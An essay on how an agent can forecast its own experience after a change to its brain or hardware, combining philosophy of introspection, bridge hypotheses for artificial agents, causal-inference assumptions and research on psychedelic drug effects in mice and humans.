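# Predicting One's Own Experience After a Change to Oneself: Reasoning from Other Minds and Direct Self-Knowledge

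## The question and two ways of answering it

Forecasting one's own experience after a change to oneself is a problem in the philosophy of mind and in the theory of rational agents. It arises for anyone who must decide whether to accept a change to the brain (or, for a machine, the hardware) they perceive and think with. Suppose a surgeon offers a woman with chronic pain an irremovable implant that will stimulate part of her brain for the rest of her life. She has never had one before. The surgeon can tell her the rate of infection and show her scans. She also wants to know how it will feel: whether the pain will vanish or merely stop bothering her, whether music will still move her, and whether she will notice the device at all.

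Self-modification means any change to the physical system that does an agent's perceiving and thinking, whether or not the agent chose it. Examples include drugs, strokes, implants, and the retraining of a neural network. A patient considering an implant can predict what she will experience in two ways. On the direct route, she remembers what earlier treatments did to her, attends to how she feels now, and imagines the rest. On the route through others, she finds people who already have the implant, works out what they experienced, and applies the finding to her own case. This second route depends on the similarity assumption, which is that she would respond to the change as they did in the respects that matter to her.

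Most people in her position would mix the two. They are still worth keeping apart, because they fail for different reasons.

### How far self-knowledge reaches

The direct route draws on memory, introspection and imagination. Introspection has the highest reputation of the three but covers the least. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), philosophers generally reserve the word for a way of learning about one's own mental states while they are going on, or just afterwards. A voter can notice what emotion starts to rise when she thinks today about her candidate losing in November, but she cannot know by introspection alone that she will be depressed if it happens. Likewise, if the patient feels some dread when she pictures life with the implant, the dread shows how her present brain reacts to the thought. It bears on the future only if her altered brain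 will react in a similar way.

Philosophers have also disputed how much better she knows herself than other people know her. On the traditional view, she has privileged access, meaning she can know her own states better than an outside observer could with the same evidence. Gilbert Ryle attacked this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). *The Rylean Theory Theory, or Inferentialism* (2015), a seminar handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, begins its account of Ryle with his claim that in principle, though not in practice, John Doe finds out about John Doe in the same ways as he finds out about Richard Roe. A man learns that he is conceited by noticing that he boasts and that he tires of conversations that don't flatter him, and he would learn it about a colleague from the same signs. Ryle's claim raises the standing of our knowledge of others, which on his view is often quick and secure, as much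 as it lowers the standing of self-knowledge, though readers tend to focus on the latter.

Some evidence from psychology supports this. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers why they had picked a pair of stockings. The position of the stockings had influenced their choice, but the shoppers seemed unaware of this, and some denied it when the experimenters suggested it. In cases like this, people's explanations of their own behaviour closely matched the guesses of outside observers, as if both groups were relying on the same folk theory.

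But full parity is hard to defend, and Ryle did not defend it. He accepted that dreams, imaginings and silent soliloquies are private in the sense that only the person having them can say what they are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* describes his position as "relative parity". Nisbett and Wilson thought that people know their current sensations with near certainty. Given these exceptions, the patient's question has two parts. The first is whether the implant will make her irritable or less interested in her work, which is a question about dispositions. Her own opinion carries little special weight on this, and she has no record of her conduct with an implant to study, whereas other patients have left such records. The second is what the device feels like to the person who has it. This belongs with the exceptions, and each existing patient has evidence about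 it that no observer has.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, goes after the exceptions. People misjudge even their present experience, Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues, and they do so about its most basic features while reflecting calmly and at leisure. Vision is his best example. The eye picks out fine detail only within one or two degrees of the centre of gaze, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. Yet most people he asks report that a wide stretch of the desk in front of them, perhaps a square foot, looks sharp all at once. He suspects that they check whether the stapler looks clear by glancing at the stapler, then do the same for the pen, and conclude that everything was clear together. When he has them hold their gaze on one point while they attend to the surroundings, most of them decide that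 they had been wrong. (If their first opinion was right and the revised one wrong, introspection has still misled them once, which is all he needs.)

Schwitzgebel's other cases concern emotion and thought. His wife tells him that he is angry about the dishes. He examines himself in good faith and finds no anger, but later concludes that her reading of his face was more reliable than his introspection. In 2002, professional philosophers of mind at a seminar in Santa Cruz spent a week discussing the experience of thinking, including whether it has a feel of its own beyond the images and emotions that accompany it. Although all of them could examine their own thinking, seventeen participants said at the end that it does and eight said that it does not.

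Much of this evidence comes from conversations rather than conventional experiments, and Schwitzgebel worries that he may have browbeaten some of the people he talked to. He also concedes that it is hard to go badly wrong about a vivid pain or a bright red object straight ahead. The patient can therefore trust herself on whether she is in severe pain today. He expects error on subtler matters, such as whether her mood has a bodily location or how rich her enjoyment of music is.

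In *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, Giustina and Kriegel (2017) reply that arguments from unreliable introspection may conflate fact-introspection, which is roughly judging *that* one's experience is of a certain sort, with thing-introspection, which is roughly being aware of the experience itself. The distinction may matter a good deal to the theory of knowledge, but it is less reassuring to a forecaster, who has to work with judgments and gets only judgments put into words from other people.

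Schwitzgebel's argument counts against both routes because other people's reports also depend on introspection. If the patient would misdescribe her own experience after the operation, then people who had the operation last year have presumably misdescribed theirs, and she would be misled by relying on their testimony.

Other people's reports are harder to use when they disagree. Suppose half the recipients describe a faint hum and half describe nothing. Either everyone is right and people respond differently to the implant, in which case the patient doesn't know which half she belongs to, or people respond alike and half the reports are wrong, in which case she doesn't know which half. Schwitzgebel faces the same choice over reports of vision and thought, and he takes the second option because human bodies vary only within limits. Feet may be bony or fat, for example, but they share the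 same basic structure. He doubts that two people with much the same physiology and behaviour could differ as much inwardly as their reports suggest. He is relying on the similarity assumption, inferring similar experience from similar bodies, and he gives that inference more weight than what people say about themselves.

Averaging many people's reports tends to cancel out errors peculiar to one person. It doesn't remove errors that nearly everybody makes, such as overestimating how much of the desk looks sharp. Only a different sort of evidence will expose those, such as a test of what people can actually make out at the edge of vision. A shared error need not matter to a patient who only wants to know what she will *say* about the implant next year, since she will probably make the same error.

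### Cai and the coloured tiles

Testimony and behaviour still leave a gap between the physical change and the experience. The patient knows where and how strongly current will flow, but to predict what she will feel, she needs some belief, however vague, about which physical states go with which experiences. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a post that develops ideas from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bensinger (2013) calls such beliefs bridge hypotheses if the believer assigns them a probability and can revise them. Vision scientists use closely related beliefs, which they call linking propositions. Bensinger explains bridge hypotheses with a toy agent named Cai.

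Cai receives a sequence of colours, cyan, yellow and magenta, in groups of four: CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY. Its task is to predict the next group. It starts from the assumption that it is a black tile in the middle of a three-by-three grid, where every tile is white, black or gray and changes from moment to moment under fixed laws. Tiles influence only the tiles directly beside, above or below them, so whatever Cai perceives must come from its four neighbours. Cai guesses that the colours in each group stand for the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. (Bensinger is careful to add that words like "guess" and "believe" mean only that Cai weights its predictions as if it believed these things.)

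We still don't know which shade produces which colour, or what the laws are. Bensinger offers two complete answers. In both, the bottom row is now black and the tiles to the west and east of Cai are white.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge from tile to colour | Black gives cyan, white gives yellow, gray gives magenta | The same, except that a gray tile to the north gives cyan |
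| Laws | Neighbouring gray and white tiles exchange shades, but a white tile with white on one side and gray on the other turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile | Neighbouring gray and white tiles exchange shades. Nothing else changes |
| Top row at present | White, white, gray | Gray, white, gray |
| Next four colours | CYCM | CMCM |

The hypotheses differ in how they explain the third group of colours, where the northern patch turned from yellow to cyan before turning back in the fourth. Under Hypothesis A, the northern tile really went from white to black and back, and the laws need two special clauses to allow this. Under Hypothesis B, a gray tile moved into the northern position by ordinary exchange and moved out again, and it looked cyan because of a quirk in how Cai perceives things to its north. B therefore has simpler physics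 than A but a more complicated bridge.

The bottom row of the table shows the result of running each set of laws forward one step, taking "exchange" to mean that every white tile touching a gray one turns gray and every gray tile touching a white one turns white. Both hypotheses then reproduce all sixteen colours that Cai has seen. Their predictions differ for the next group, where the western patch should be yellow if A is true and magenta if B is true. Until Cai sees that group, its data fit both hypotheses equally well, and any preference it has must come from how it weighs a complication in the laws against a complication in the bridge.

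Bensinger does not think either kind of simplicity should always take priority. An agent that allows arbitrarily complicated bridges can defend absurd physics, such as a universe made of a single apricot in which each atom has its own link to some complex experience. But if the agent accepts only very simple bridges, it will conclude that the world is made of objects shaped exactly like its sensations.

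The bridges so far link Cai's surroundings to its colours. The patient needs the kind that links an agent's own hardware to its experience. Humans are not born knowing these bridges. Aristotle, for example, thought that the brain cooled the blood. People reasoned from others to themselves before anyone had a theory of doing so. As Bensinger tells it, they found out about neurons by opening the heads of others who looked like them, putting the gray organ under a microscope, and concluding that the organ in their own heads did the same work.

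Cai's case also shows why one's own history is not enough to predict the effect of an untried change. If the tile to the north had never been gray, a bridge with the extra clause in Hypothesis B would have fitted Cai's whole history as well as a bridge without it. The patient's history has the same kind of gap. Countless bridges agree about every state her brain has been in so far but disagree about the state the implant will put it in. She can use other people's experience to tell these bridges apart, as long as a single bridge covers their brains and hers.

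For this reason Bensinger argues against giving an artificial agent fixed bridges that it could never doubt. Its designers are not certain how its perceptual states arise from physics, and making the agent certain would not fix that, especially if its hardware is going to change. (AIXI, the theoretical agent that he and Yudkowsky criticise, has no bridge hypotheses about its own hardware at all.) In a follow-up post, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger (2014) admits that revisable bridges are awkward too. A scheme that works well in one kind of brain might fail to predict the radically new experience that comes from extending one's visual cortex onto new hardware. The hope is that the agent would then notice its mistake and quickly update towards better ideas, which is reasonable if the agent can recover from the mistake. A commenter under the post raises a point closer to the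 patient's problem, that it can be hard to decide whether a given bridge hypothesis concerns another agent's experience or that of one's own future self.

### Holland's two assumptions

Statisticians have a vocabulary that fits both routes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, builds on work by Donald Rubin and starts from units, which may be people, plots of land or pieces of laboratory equipment. Each unit $u$ can receive a treatment $t$ or a control $c$. $Y_t(u)$ is the response one would measure on the unit after the treatment, and $Y_c(u)$ the response one would measure on the same unit after the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference

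$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit. A child who spends fourth grade on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the standard one. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He describes assumptions that make causal inference possible despite this problem, but an experimenter cannot fully test any of them.

One way is to use the same unit twice, which requires two assumptions. Temporal stability holds if the response to the control does not depend on when one applies it. Causal transience holds if exposure to the control does not change how the unit later responds to the treatment. People rely on both whenever they flick a light switch and conclude that it turned on the light. The room was dark a moment ago, and they assume it would have stayed dark. They would be less sure if the bulb had been flickering on its own all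 evening.

The other way is to use two units and assume that they are alike. This assumption, called unit homogeneity, means that $Y_t(u_1) = Y_t(u_2)$ and $Y_c(u_1) = Y_c(u_2)$, so one can treat the first unit, leave the second alone, and take the difference between their outcomes. Laboratory scientists make the assumption plausible by preparing samples that look identical in every relevant respect, though the samples may still differ.

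Holland was writing about measuring effects, but his assumptions also apply to the patient's forecast. If she predicts from her own experience, she assumes that aspirin's effect on her is stable over time, so since it eased her headaches last year, it will ease this one. Predicting from other people's experience requires her to assume homogeneity, which is the statistical version of the similarity assumption.

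She may not need the full strength of it. Holland also defines a weaker premise, constant effect, on which the treatment shifts every unit by the same amount $T$ even if the units start from different places. Then

$$Y_t(\text{patient}) = Y_c(\text{patient}) + T,$$

where other people supply $T$ and the patient supplies her own starting point by introspection. If the implant lowers everyone's pain by three points on a ten-point scale, someone at eight can expect five, although the people in the trial started at six. Researchers can check this premise in part, by splitting the recipients into groups and seeing whether the average effect differs between them. If it does, the premise is false, and the average may be irrelevant to the one person who is asking. There is a further limit which a pain score conceals. Adding $T$ makes sense for quantities, and a feeling of a kind that the patient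 has never had is not a quantity of anything she has now.

She should also ask how the recipients came to have the treatment. Holland points out that the average response among treated units can differ from the average if all units were treated. People who agree to brain surgery may be in worse pain, or more hopeful, than those who refuse. Random assignment removes this difference on average, but few people will let chance decide whether they have an irreversible operation.

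Despite these weaknesses, the patient may have little else to rely on. Temporal stability lets her predict a later response from an earlier one, but her life so far has given her thousands of readings of $Y_c$ and none of $Y_t$. If the change were reversible, she could try it once, let it wear off, and rely on stability the next time, assuming the trial had no lasting effect on her. If the change is irreversible, she cannot try it without committing to it. She will then know how it feels, as far as anyone can know this by introspection, but only after the decision the forecast was meant to inform.

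Imagination does not supply the missing value either. Her untreated brain produces what she imagines, so it is one more fact about her under $c$. Imagination can still help her if the implant resembles something she has been through, perhaps a numbing injection. But she is then relying on a likeness between two treatments, and she cannot learn from her own past how far that likeness goes. People who already have the implant can tell her something about it, if she is enough like them.

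## An untried hallucinogen: reasoning from other brains back to one's own

A hallucinogen makes an easier test of the route through others than an implant does. The drug wears off, thousands of people have written down what it did to them, and laboratories can give it to animals. Bensinger uses the example himself in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for him and Yudkowsky, and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia points out that humans also have trouble predicting the results of changes they have never tried on themselves. Rob mostly agrees. He knows little about his own brain and not much about how its states go with his experiences, so he could not predict in any detail what a new hallucinogen would do to him. But he can experiment on other physical systems, such as humans, mice and computers that simulate brains, and then reason in four steps:

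1. He models how those other brains respond physically to the drug.
2. He applies to them the bridge hypotheses that he accepts in his own case.
3. He infers what they experience on the drug.
4. He concludes that he would probably experience something similar.

Rob needs the similarity assumption twice. At step 2, he assumes that a brain state that goes with a certain experience in him goes with the same experience in other people. At step 4, he assumes that the drug would put his brain into much the same state as theirs. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Two people's brain states might correspond to experiences in the same way, but their livers might differ, so that twice as much of the drug reaches one person's blood. Or the drug might put both brains into the same state, but that state might feel different to each person.

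In return, Rob gets evidence about brain states he has never been in. (AIXI could model other people's brains at least as well as Rob can, but it does not regard itself as one of them, so it never reaches step 4.)

### Mill, Russell and the single case

Step 2 is an old argument, best known from John Stuart Mill's *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865). Mill asks how he knows that the walking and speaking figures around him have feelings. In his own case he finds a regular sequence in which something happens to his body, he feels something, and then he behaves in a certain way. In other people he can observe only the first and last of these. He infers the feeling because their bodies are like his and they behave as he does when he has feelings.

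Bertrand Russell tried to state the principle behind this argument from analogy in *Human Knowledge* (1948). Roughly, if every B we could check had A as a cause, then A is probably a cause of most Bs, including those we cannot check. If Russell hears the words "I'm thirsty" and isn't thirsty himself, he can infer that somebody else is.

Thirst is a convenient example because Russell has been thirsty, so the feeling he attributes to the other person is like one he has had. Someone who has never taken a hallucinogen may have no such feeling to draw on. He can infer by analogy that users are frightened, delighted or sick, since he has been all of these. But if the drug also produces an experience unlike any he has had, he can infer by analogy only that they are experiencing *something*.

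Critics of the argument have more often attacked its reliance on one case. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks how he can generalise the one case "so irresponsibly". He is discussing how people learn what the word "pain" means, but the complaint applies here too. Mill has felt things thousands of times, but this doesn't help much because all of those observations come from him. They show that the sequence is regular in him, but not how much people differ. Similarly, a man who weighs himself every morning for forty years will not find out how much men's weights vary.

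Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson defended the inference in *The Analogical Inference to Other Minds* (1972), denying that a single case is always too few. If we have reason to think that the case shows a causal connection, we can expect like causes to have like effects elsewhere. Mill had noticed this in *A System of Logic* (1843). When a careful chemist reports the properties of a new substance, we believe that they hold for every sample, even if the chemist examined only one. By contrast, we would accept one reliable witness's report of a gray crow, even though people have seen countless crows, all of them black.

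Hyslop and Jackson's reply works fairly well for the step out, from Rob's experience to other people's. If a physical state of the brain is enough to produce an experience in Rob, it would be odd if an exactly similar state produced a different one in his neighbour. The reply gives much less support to the step back, from other people's experience to Rob's. That step depends on the same dose putting two brains into the same state, and bodies vary as crows do, unlike samples of a pure chemical. Rob would have to learn how much they vary from other people's cases, since his own can't show him.

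Philosophers also object that nobody can check the conclusion of the argument from analogy, since nobody can look into another mind. Rob is better off than Mill because his final conclusion is about himself, so he can check it by taking the drug.

### Whether the detour is circular

Rob starts from a belief about his own experience, applies it to other people, and ends with a belief about his own experience. This looks suspicious. Some notation helps to show what he gets out of it. Write $f_i(d)$ for the state into which the drug $d$ puts person $i$'s brain, and $g_i$ for the bridge that leads from $i$'s brain states to $i$'s experiences. Rob wants to know

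$$g_{\text{Rob}}(f_{\text{Rob}}(d)).$$

At step 1 he learns $f_i(d)$ by studying other people. Step 2 lets him use $g_{\text{Rob}}$ in place of $g_i$, and step 4 lets him use $f_i$ in place of $f_{\text{Rob}}$. His forecast is therefore

$$g_{\text{Rob}}(f_i(d)).$$

The argument is not circular, because $f_i(d)$ is a fact about the world that Rob did not know at the start. But the formula does not include $g_i$, the other people's bridge, so Rob's forecast for himself can be right even if he is wrong about what they feel. Suppose a certain state of the visual cortex makes Rob see green and everybody else see red. When he learns that the drug puts other people into this state, he wrongly concludes that they see green, but he still correctly predicts that he will see green himself.

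This is convenient for the forecast, but it makes steps 2 and 3 seem unnecessary. Rob could have skipped other people's experiences, assumed that his brain would respond physically as theirs do, and applied his own bridge to the result. More seriously, many bridges fit his whole past but disagree about the untried state, as with Cai and the gray tile. If he picks one, uses it to infer other people's experiences from their brains, and then predicts his own experience from theirs, his prediction only repeats the guess he made when he picked that bridge.

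Rob can predict better if the other people can tell him what they experienced. Bensinger doesn't mention such reports in the passage, though readers naturally assume them. Suppose Rob's bridge implies that the drug should feel like dreaming, because users' brains show some of the activity of dreaming sleep. The users tell him that they were wide awake throughout and that the wallpaper was moving. He has now found a mistake in his bridge that his own life could never have revealed, and he can correct it before he takes the drug. Other people's experiences now matter to his prediction because he is using them to test his theory.

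Robert Pargetter, in *The Scientific Inference to Other Minds* (1984), argued that we believe in other people's mental states, as we believe in other scientific hypotheses, because they explain what we observe. This account suits the drug better than analogy does. If users who have never met describe the same moving wallpaper, the best explanation may be that they had an experience the listener has never had.

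When Rob relies on what users say, he learns $g_i(f_i(d))$, the users' experience under their own bridge, as far as their words convey it. If their bridge differs from his, the difference no longer cancels out, so he needs both halves of the similarity assumption to hold. He also needs the users to describe themselves accurately.

### Weighing 25 users against one's own imagination

Similarity comes in degrees, so it helps to quantify it. Suppose a volunteer in a drug trial wants to predict how intense his first session will be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Twenty-five earlier users gave their first sessions a mean rating of 60. He imagines the session and guesses 30, and his errors in guesses of this kind have a standard deviation (SD) of 30 points.

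The usual way to combine two independent forecasts is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The volunteer's imagination has a variance of $30^2 = 900$. The forecast from the users can go wrong for two reasons. He may differ from the average person, and the 25 users may not have been quite average themselves. If people differ with an SD of $\sigma$, the variances for these two errors add up to

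$$v = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{25}.$$

The combined forecast and its SD are then

$$\frac{60/v + 30/900}{1/v + 1/900} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{1}{1/v + 1/900}}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 15, then $v$ is $225 + 9 = 234$, and the users get a weight of $900/(900+234)$, or 79%. If $\sigma$ is 60, then $v$ is $3600 + 144 = 3744$ and their weight falls to 19%.

| SD between people | Variance of the users' forecast | Weight on the users | Combined forecast | SD of the combined forecast |
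|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 234 | 79% | 54 | 14 |
| 60 | 3744 | 19% | 36 | 27 |

The volunteer has the same 25 ratings and the same imagination in both rows. Only the similarity between people differs, and that difference moves his forecast from somewhat above the middle of the scale to well below it. The two sources get equal weight when $\sigma$ is a little over 29.

More users would hardly help him. With a million, the second part of the variance would vanish, but the SD in the top row would drop only from 13.6 to 13.4. Even a single user would have given him a forecast of 50 with an SD of 17. He needs users who resemble him more closely. If he can find 25 of his own age, on his dose and in his state of mind, who differ from one another less than users in general do, he can put a smaller $\sigma$ into the formula.

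The example treats both SDs as known. The volunteer can estimate $\sigma$ from the 25 ratings, with a standard error of about 14% if they follow a bell curve. The SD for his imagination is harder to estimate. He might use his record of guessing how other new experiences would turn out, but that record includes no state like this one. He might instead ask how far off earlier volunteers were when they guessed before their first session, in which case he would be relying on other people to decide how much to trust his own imagination.

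The formula also assumes that the errors in the forecasts are independent, but someone who has spent an evening reading about other people's trips will imagine something like what he read. Combining the forecasts would then count the same evidence twice. An SD of 60 is also impossible on this scale. Scores between 0 and 100 with a mean of 60 can have an SD of at most 49, and only if everybody answers either 0 or 100. Even with an SD of 49, the combined forecast would be about 38, so the conclusion from the bottom row still holds.

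### Predicting potency from mice

Rob mentions mice among the systems he could experiment on, and pharmacologists have experimented on them for decades. Within minutes of being injected with LSD, a mouse starts jerking its head rapidly from side to side. The jerk has no obvious counterpart in people on LSD, but it depends on the same protein as the drug's hallucinogenic effects in people. This protein, the 5-HT2A receptor, sits on nerve cells and responds to the messenger chemical serotonin. Most classic hallucinogens activate it.

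Halberstadt, Chatha and colleagues (2020) tested whether the drugs that are more potent at making mice twitch their heads are also more potent hallucinogens in people. They cemented a small magnet to each mouse's skull, put the mouse in a glass cylinder inside a coil, and counted head twitches for half an hour from the voltage induced in the coil. For each drug, they calculated the dose that produced half the maximal response. Combined with earlier work, this gave them mouse potencies for 40 drugs. They also had usable human doses for 36, taken from clinical trials, compilations by the chemists Alexander Shulgin and Daniel Trachsel, and websites where users share their experiences. The correlation between mouse and human potency was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.97), across drugs whose human doses span almost four orders of magnitude.

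They found much the same in rats. In older experiments, researchers had trained rats to press one lever after an injection of a hallucinogen and another after salt water, then given them a different drug and watched which lever they pressed. This is about the closest anyone can get to testing whether one drug feels like another to a rat. The doses at which rats pressed the hallucinogen lever correlated with the doses at which mice twitched. The correlation was 0.95 across 16 drugs for rats trained on LSD, and 0.96 across 21 drugs for rats trained on DOM, a hallucinogenic amphetamine.

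A pharmacologist can use the mouse result to predict a human dose without a bridge hypothesis, or any view on what the mouse feels or whether it feels anything. She still has to assume that mice and humans are similar enough for the inference to hold, but she can test that assumption because the doses for both species are known for 36 drugs. The best available answer to the worry about generalising from one case is to try the inference on treatments where both outcomes are known and, if it works, extend it to the next treatment. Halberstadt and colleagues did not forecast the human dose of a new drug and then check it, but left that step to later studies.

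The method also has known failures. Fenfluramine, which raises serotonin indirectly, makes rodents twitch but is not a hallucinogen in humans. And one common strain of mouse twitches far more than another on the same drug.

A correlation of 0.94 can also leave an error large enough to matter to the person who takes the drug. If, for illustration, human potencies had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude on a log scale, the typical error would be about a third of an order of magnitude, or a factor of two. That is small beside a ten-thousandfold range, but a twofold difference in dose can change the experience. In the double-blind trial reported in *Direct comparison of the acute effects of lysergic acid diethylamide and psilocybin*, 28 people took LSD at both 100 and 200 micrograms. They reported more anxiety, more impairment of control and thought, and more ego dissolution (the sense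 that the boundary between oneself and the world is breaking down) at the higher dose.

Potency is only a guide to dose. DiPT, a relative of DMT, also made the mice twitch, but Halberstadt and colleagues left it out of the comparison with humans because, at the doses people usually take, it distorts hearing and does not produce psychedelic effects. A musician with only the mouse data might get the dose about right but could not tell from the twitches that DiPT would distort the sound of a piano. Halberstadt and colleagues stress that the twitch does not model the subjective effects of hallucinogens.

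### Predicting what the experience is like

Researchers have used written reports from users to study what kind of experience each drug produces. Zamberlan, Sanz and colleagues (2018), in *The Varieties of the Psychedelic Experience*, compared these reports with the receptors each drug binds to. According to the review *Language as a Window Into the Altered State of Consciousness*, the drugs whose users described visual changes were those that bind strongly to 5-HT2A.

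Ballentine, Friedman and Bzdok (2022), in *Trips and neurotransmitters*, did this on a larger scale. They took 6,850 reports on 27 drugs from Erowid, a website that collects accounts of drug use, with as few as 34 reports for one drug and 1,173 for LSD. They counted how often each of 14,410 words occurred in each report and reduced the counts to 800 themes. They also had data on how strongly each drug binds to 40 receptors and similar targets. They then weighted the themes to give each report one score and the receptors to give it another, choosing the weights that made the two scores correlate as highly as possible across all the reports. Next they looked for the best pair of weightings whose scores were uncorrelated with those of the first pair, and so on.

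They found eight such patterns, with correlations from 0.85 down to 0.60. In the first, words such as "universe", "existence" and "entity" at one end went with DMT, salvinorin A and ketamine, while "visuals", "nausea" and "fatigue" at the other end went with strong binding to 5-HT2A. One end of the second pattern consisted of words about hearing, such as "pitch", "ringing" and "music", and was overwhelmingly associated with DiPT. The reports therefore describe what the drugs feel like, which the twitching of mice could not show.

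The study does not show that one could predict what an untried drug would be like by measuring its receptor profile. All reports on the same drug share one profile, so the 6,850 reports supply only 27 profiles, each with 40 numbers. With more numbers than drugs, one can usually find a weighting of the receptors that reproduces any ranking of the drugs, even one unrelated to pharmacology. The high correlations therefore show that people write differently about different drugs, but they are weak evidence that the receptors with large weights are responsible. The significance test has the same limitation, because Ballentine and colleagues shuffled the profiles among individual reports, which removes the grouping of reports by drug as well as their link to the receptors.

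The DiPT pattern has the same one-case problem. If DiPT is nearly the only drug whose users write about pitch, the receptors that seem to produce distorted hearing are just the ones DiPT binds to, and one drug is not enough to show which of them matters. A better test would leave out one drug, fit the model to the other 26, predict the words for the missing drug from its receptors, and compare them with what users wrote. Ballentine and colleagues describe no such test and call their work a proof of principle. They also say that their analysis is correlational and that binding strength does not show whether a drug activates or blocks a receptor.

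Some of the words may have little to do with experience. "Inhale", "lungs" and "seconds" appear with "universe" in the first pattern, and Ballentine and colleagues read them as signs of an altered sense of time. They may instead appear because people smoke DMT and salvinorin A, and both drugs take effect and wear off within minutes. "Methadone" and "withdrawals" are associated with ibogaine, presumably because people take it to stop using opiates.

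It is easier to predict how a drug will feel if other people have already taken it. In *Defining 'psychedelic'*, more than 200 people who had taken psilocybin (the active compound in magic mushrooms), ketamine and MDMA rated all three. A machine-learning classifier could tell from the ratings alone which drug a person was describing. Psilocybin stood out for visions and insight, ketamine for dissociation, and MDMA for loving feelings. The classifier would have struggled if experiences differed as much from person to person as they do from drug to drug. The raters knew what they had taken, and they may have learnt from friends what they ought to feel. Still, a newcomer to ketamine has good reason to expect dissociation.

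People can also reason from one drug to another. In the double-blind comparison of LSD and psilocybin, 30 milligrams of psilocybin felt much like either dose of LSD, although the effects of LSD lasted longer. Somebody who knows LSD can therefore use the direct route to forecast psilocybin, but only because 28 other people established how alike the drugs are. The only rating on which the higher dose of LSD exceeded the 30 milligrams of psilocybin was ineffability, the sense that words cannot describe the experience. A high score there is a warning to anyone who relies on reports. (A theory of how the drug acts on the brain can sometimes do without them, and the geometric patterns that people see on hallucinogens are the best example.)

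### How much people differ on the same dose

The weighted forecast depended on $\sigma$, the SD between people. A drug has no single $\sigma$, because people may agree closely on one aspect of an experience and hardly at all on another. In *Human brain changes after first psilocybin use*, all but one of the first-time users called a 25-milligram dose the most unusual state of consciousness of their lives, and the exception put it in the top five. A newcomer can therefore be nearly certain that his own past contains nothing much like it. But half of the 62 adults who took psilocybin for *Psychedelics align brain activity with context* ranked the experience among the most meaningful of their lives, so a newcomer has about an even chance of doing the same.

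Part of the variation is chemical. The body breaks down LSD partly with an enzyme called CYP2D6, and people inherit more or less active versions of it. *A systematic review of the pharmacokinetics of classical serotonergic psychedelic compounds* describes substantial differences between people in LSD blood levels. The enzyme is one plausible cause, and the review cites a proposal to halve the dose for people whose version works poorly. A person can't learn which version he has by introspection, but he can take a genetic test and interpret the result because researchers have measured blood levels in other people.

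To account for more of the variation, Vizeli, Studerus and colleagues (2024) pooled nine trials from Basel in *Pharmacological and non-pharmacological predictors of the LSD experience in healthy participants*. In these trials, 213 healthy people took LSD in 297 sessions, at doses from about 25 to 200 micrograms. The analysis related 19 facts about each session to 29 outcomes. Dose was the strongest predictor of most outcomes, followed by how well people felt just before they took the drug, which predicted blissful states, spiritual experience and "good drug effect" better than dose did. People who were anxious beforehand reported more anxiety during the session, while those who had taken hallucinogens before reported less. People who scored high on openness to experience had more mystical experiences. Body weight made little difference.

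The volunteer can therefore use introspection for something more useful than imagining the session. He can ask himself how he feels this morning, then look up how the session went for people who felt the same way beforehand.

It is less clear how well these findings apply to new people. Vizeli and colleagues' analysis accounts for sessions that have already taken place, which is easier than forecasting new ones. The predictors also differ between drugs. *Prediction of Psilocybin Response in Healthy Volunteers* (Studerus, Gamma and colleagues, 2012) analysed 409 doses of psilocybin in 261 people and also found that dose mattered most. But younger people had a harder time on psilocybin, whereas older people in the LSD trials reported more "bad drug effects", a rating that includes nausea. Anxiety beforehand was associated with a difficult session on LSD but not on psilocybin. These differences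 are a reason for caution about applying predictors from one drug to another, even when the drugs feel as similar as these two do.

In *Predicting Responses to Psychedelics*, Haijen, Kaelen and colleagues (2018) followed people who were planning to take a psychedelic on their own initiative, unlike trial volunteers, who have passed a health check and take a measured dose in a hospital. Lipson, Kettner and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these data in *Baseline Mood and "Relational Triad" Predict Acute Qualities of Psychedelic Experience*. Participants answered questions about their mood a week beforehand and described the experience the day after. Those who had been more depressed or anxious tended to have more challenging experiences, with more fear, grief or paranoia, but no fewer mystical ones. Those with greater wellbeing tended to have more mystical experiences and fewer challenging ones.

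Mystical and challenging experiences were also weakly and positively correlated with each other. A trip may well be both good and bad, so asking only which it will be is a poor way to put the question. Of the 654 people who completed the first survey, 379 completed the one after the experience. The two groups looked similar at the start, but nobody knows what the other 275 went through, or how many of them took the drug.

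Haijen and colleagues called responses to psychedelics "notoriously difficult to predict", and more recent work has not overturned this. Researchers have since built a questionnaire to predict them, the Imperial Psychedelic Predictor Scale, but *Stroboscopic light stimulation as a controllable probe of the psilocybin state* describes its predictive power outside the laboratory as modest. Some of the variation may be impossible for any such questionnaire to predict. The review *Animal models in psychedelic research* notes that even mice raised under standard conditions differ in behaviour and brain structure. *Dose–response relationships of psilocybin-induced subjective experiences in humans* describes considerable variation within the same person from one session to the next, so even someone who has taken the drug before cannot be sure what the next session will be like.

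Sometimes, though, a person's own past experience is a better guide than everyone else's. *The phenomenology of psilocybin's experience mediates subsequent persistent psychological effects* describes a participant who, to the researchers' surprise, felt nothing on psilocybin, although the drug had reached adequate levels in the blood. Before the first session, nobody reasoning sensibly from other users' experiences would have predicted no effect. The participant took psilocybin a second time and again felt nothing.

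## AIXI and the anvil: an agent that cannot count itself among the others

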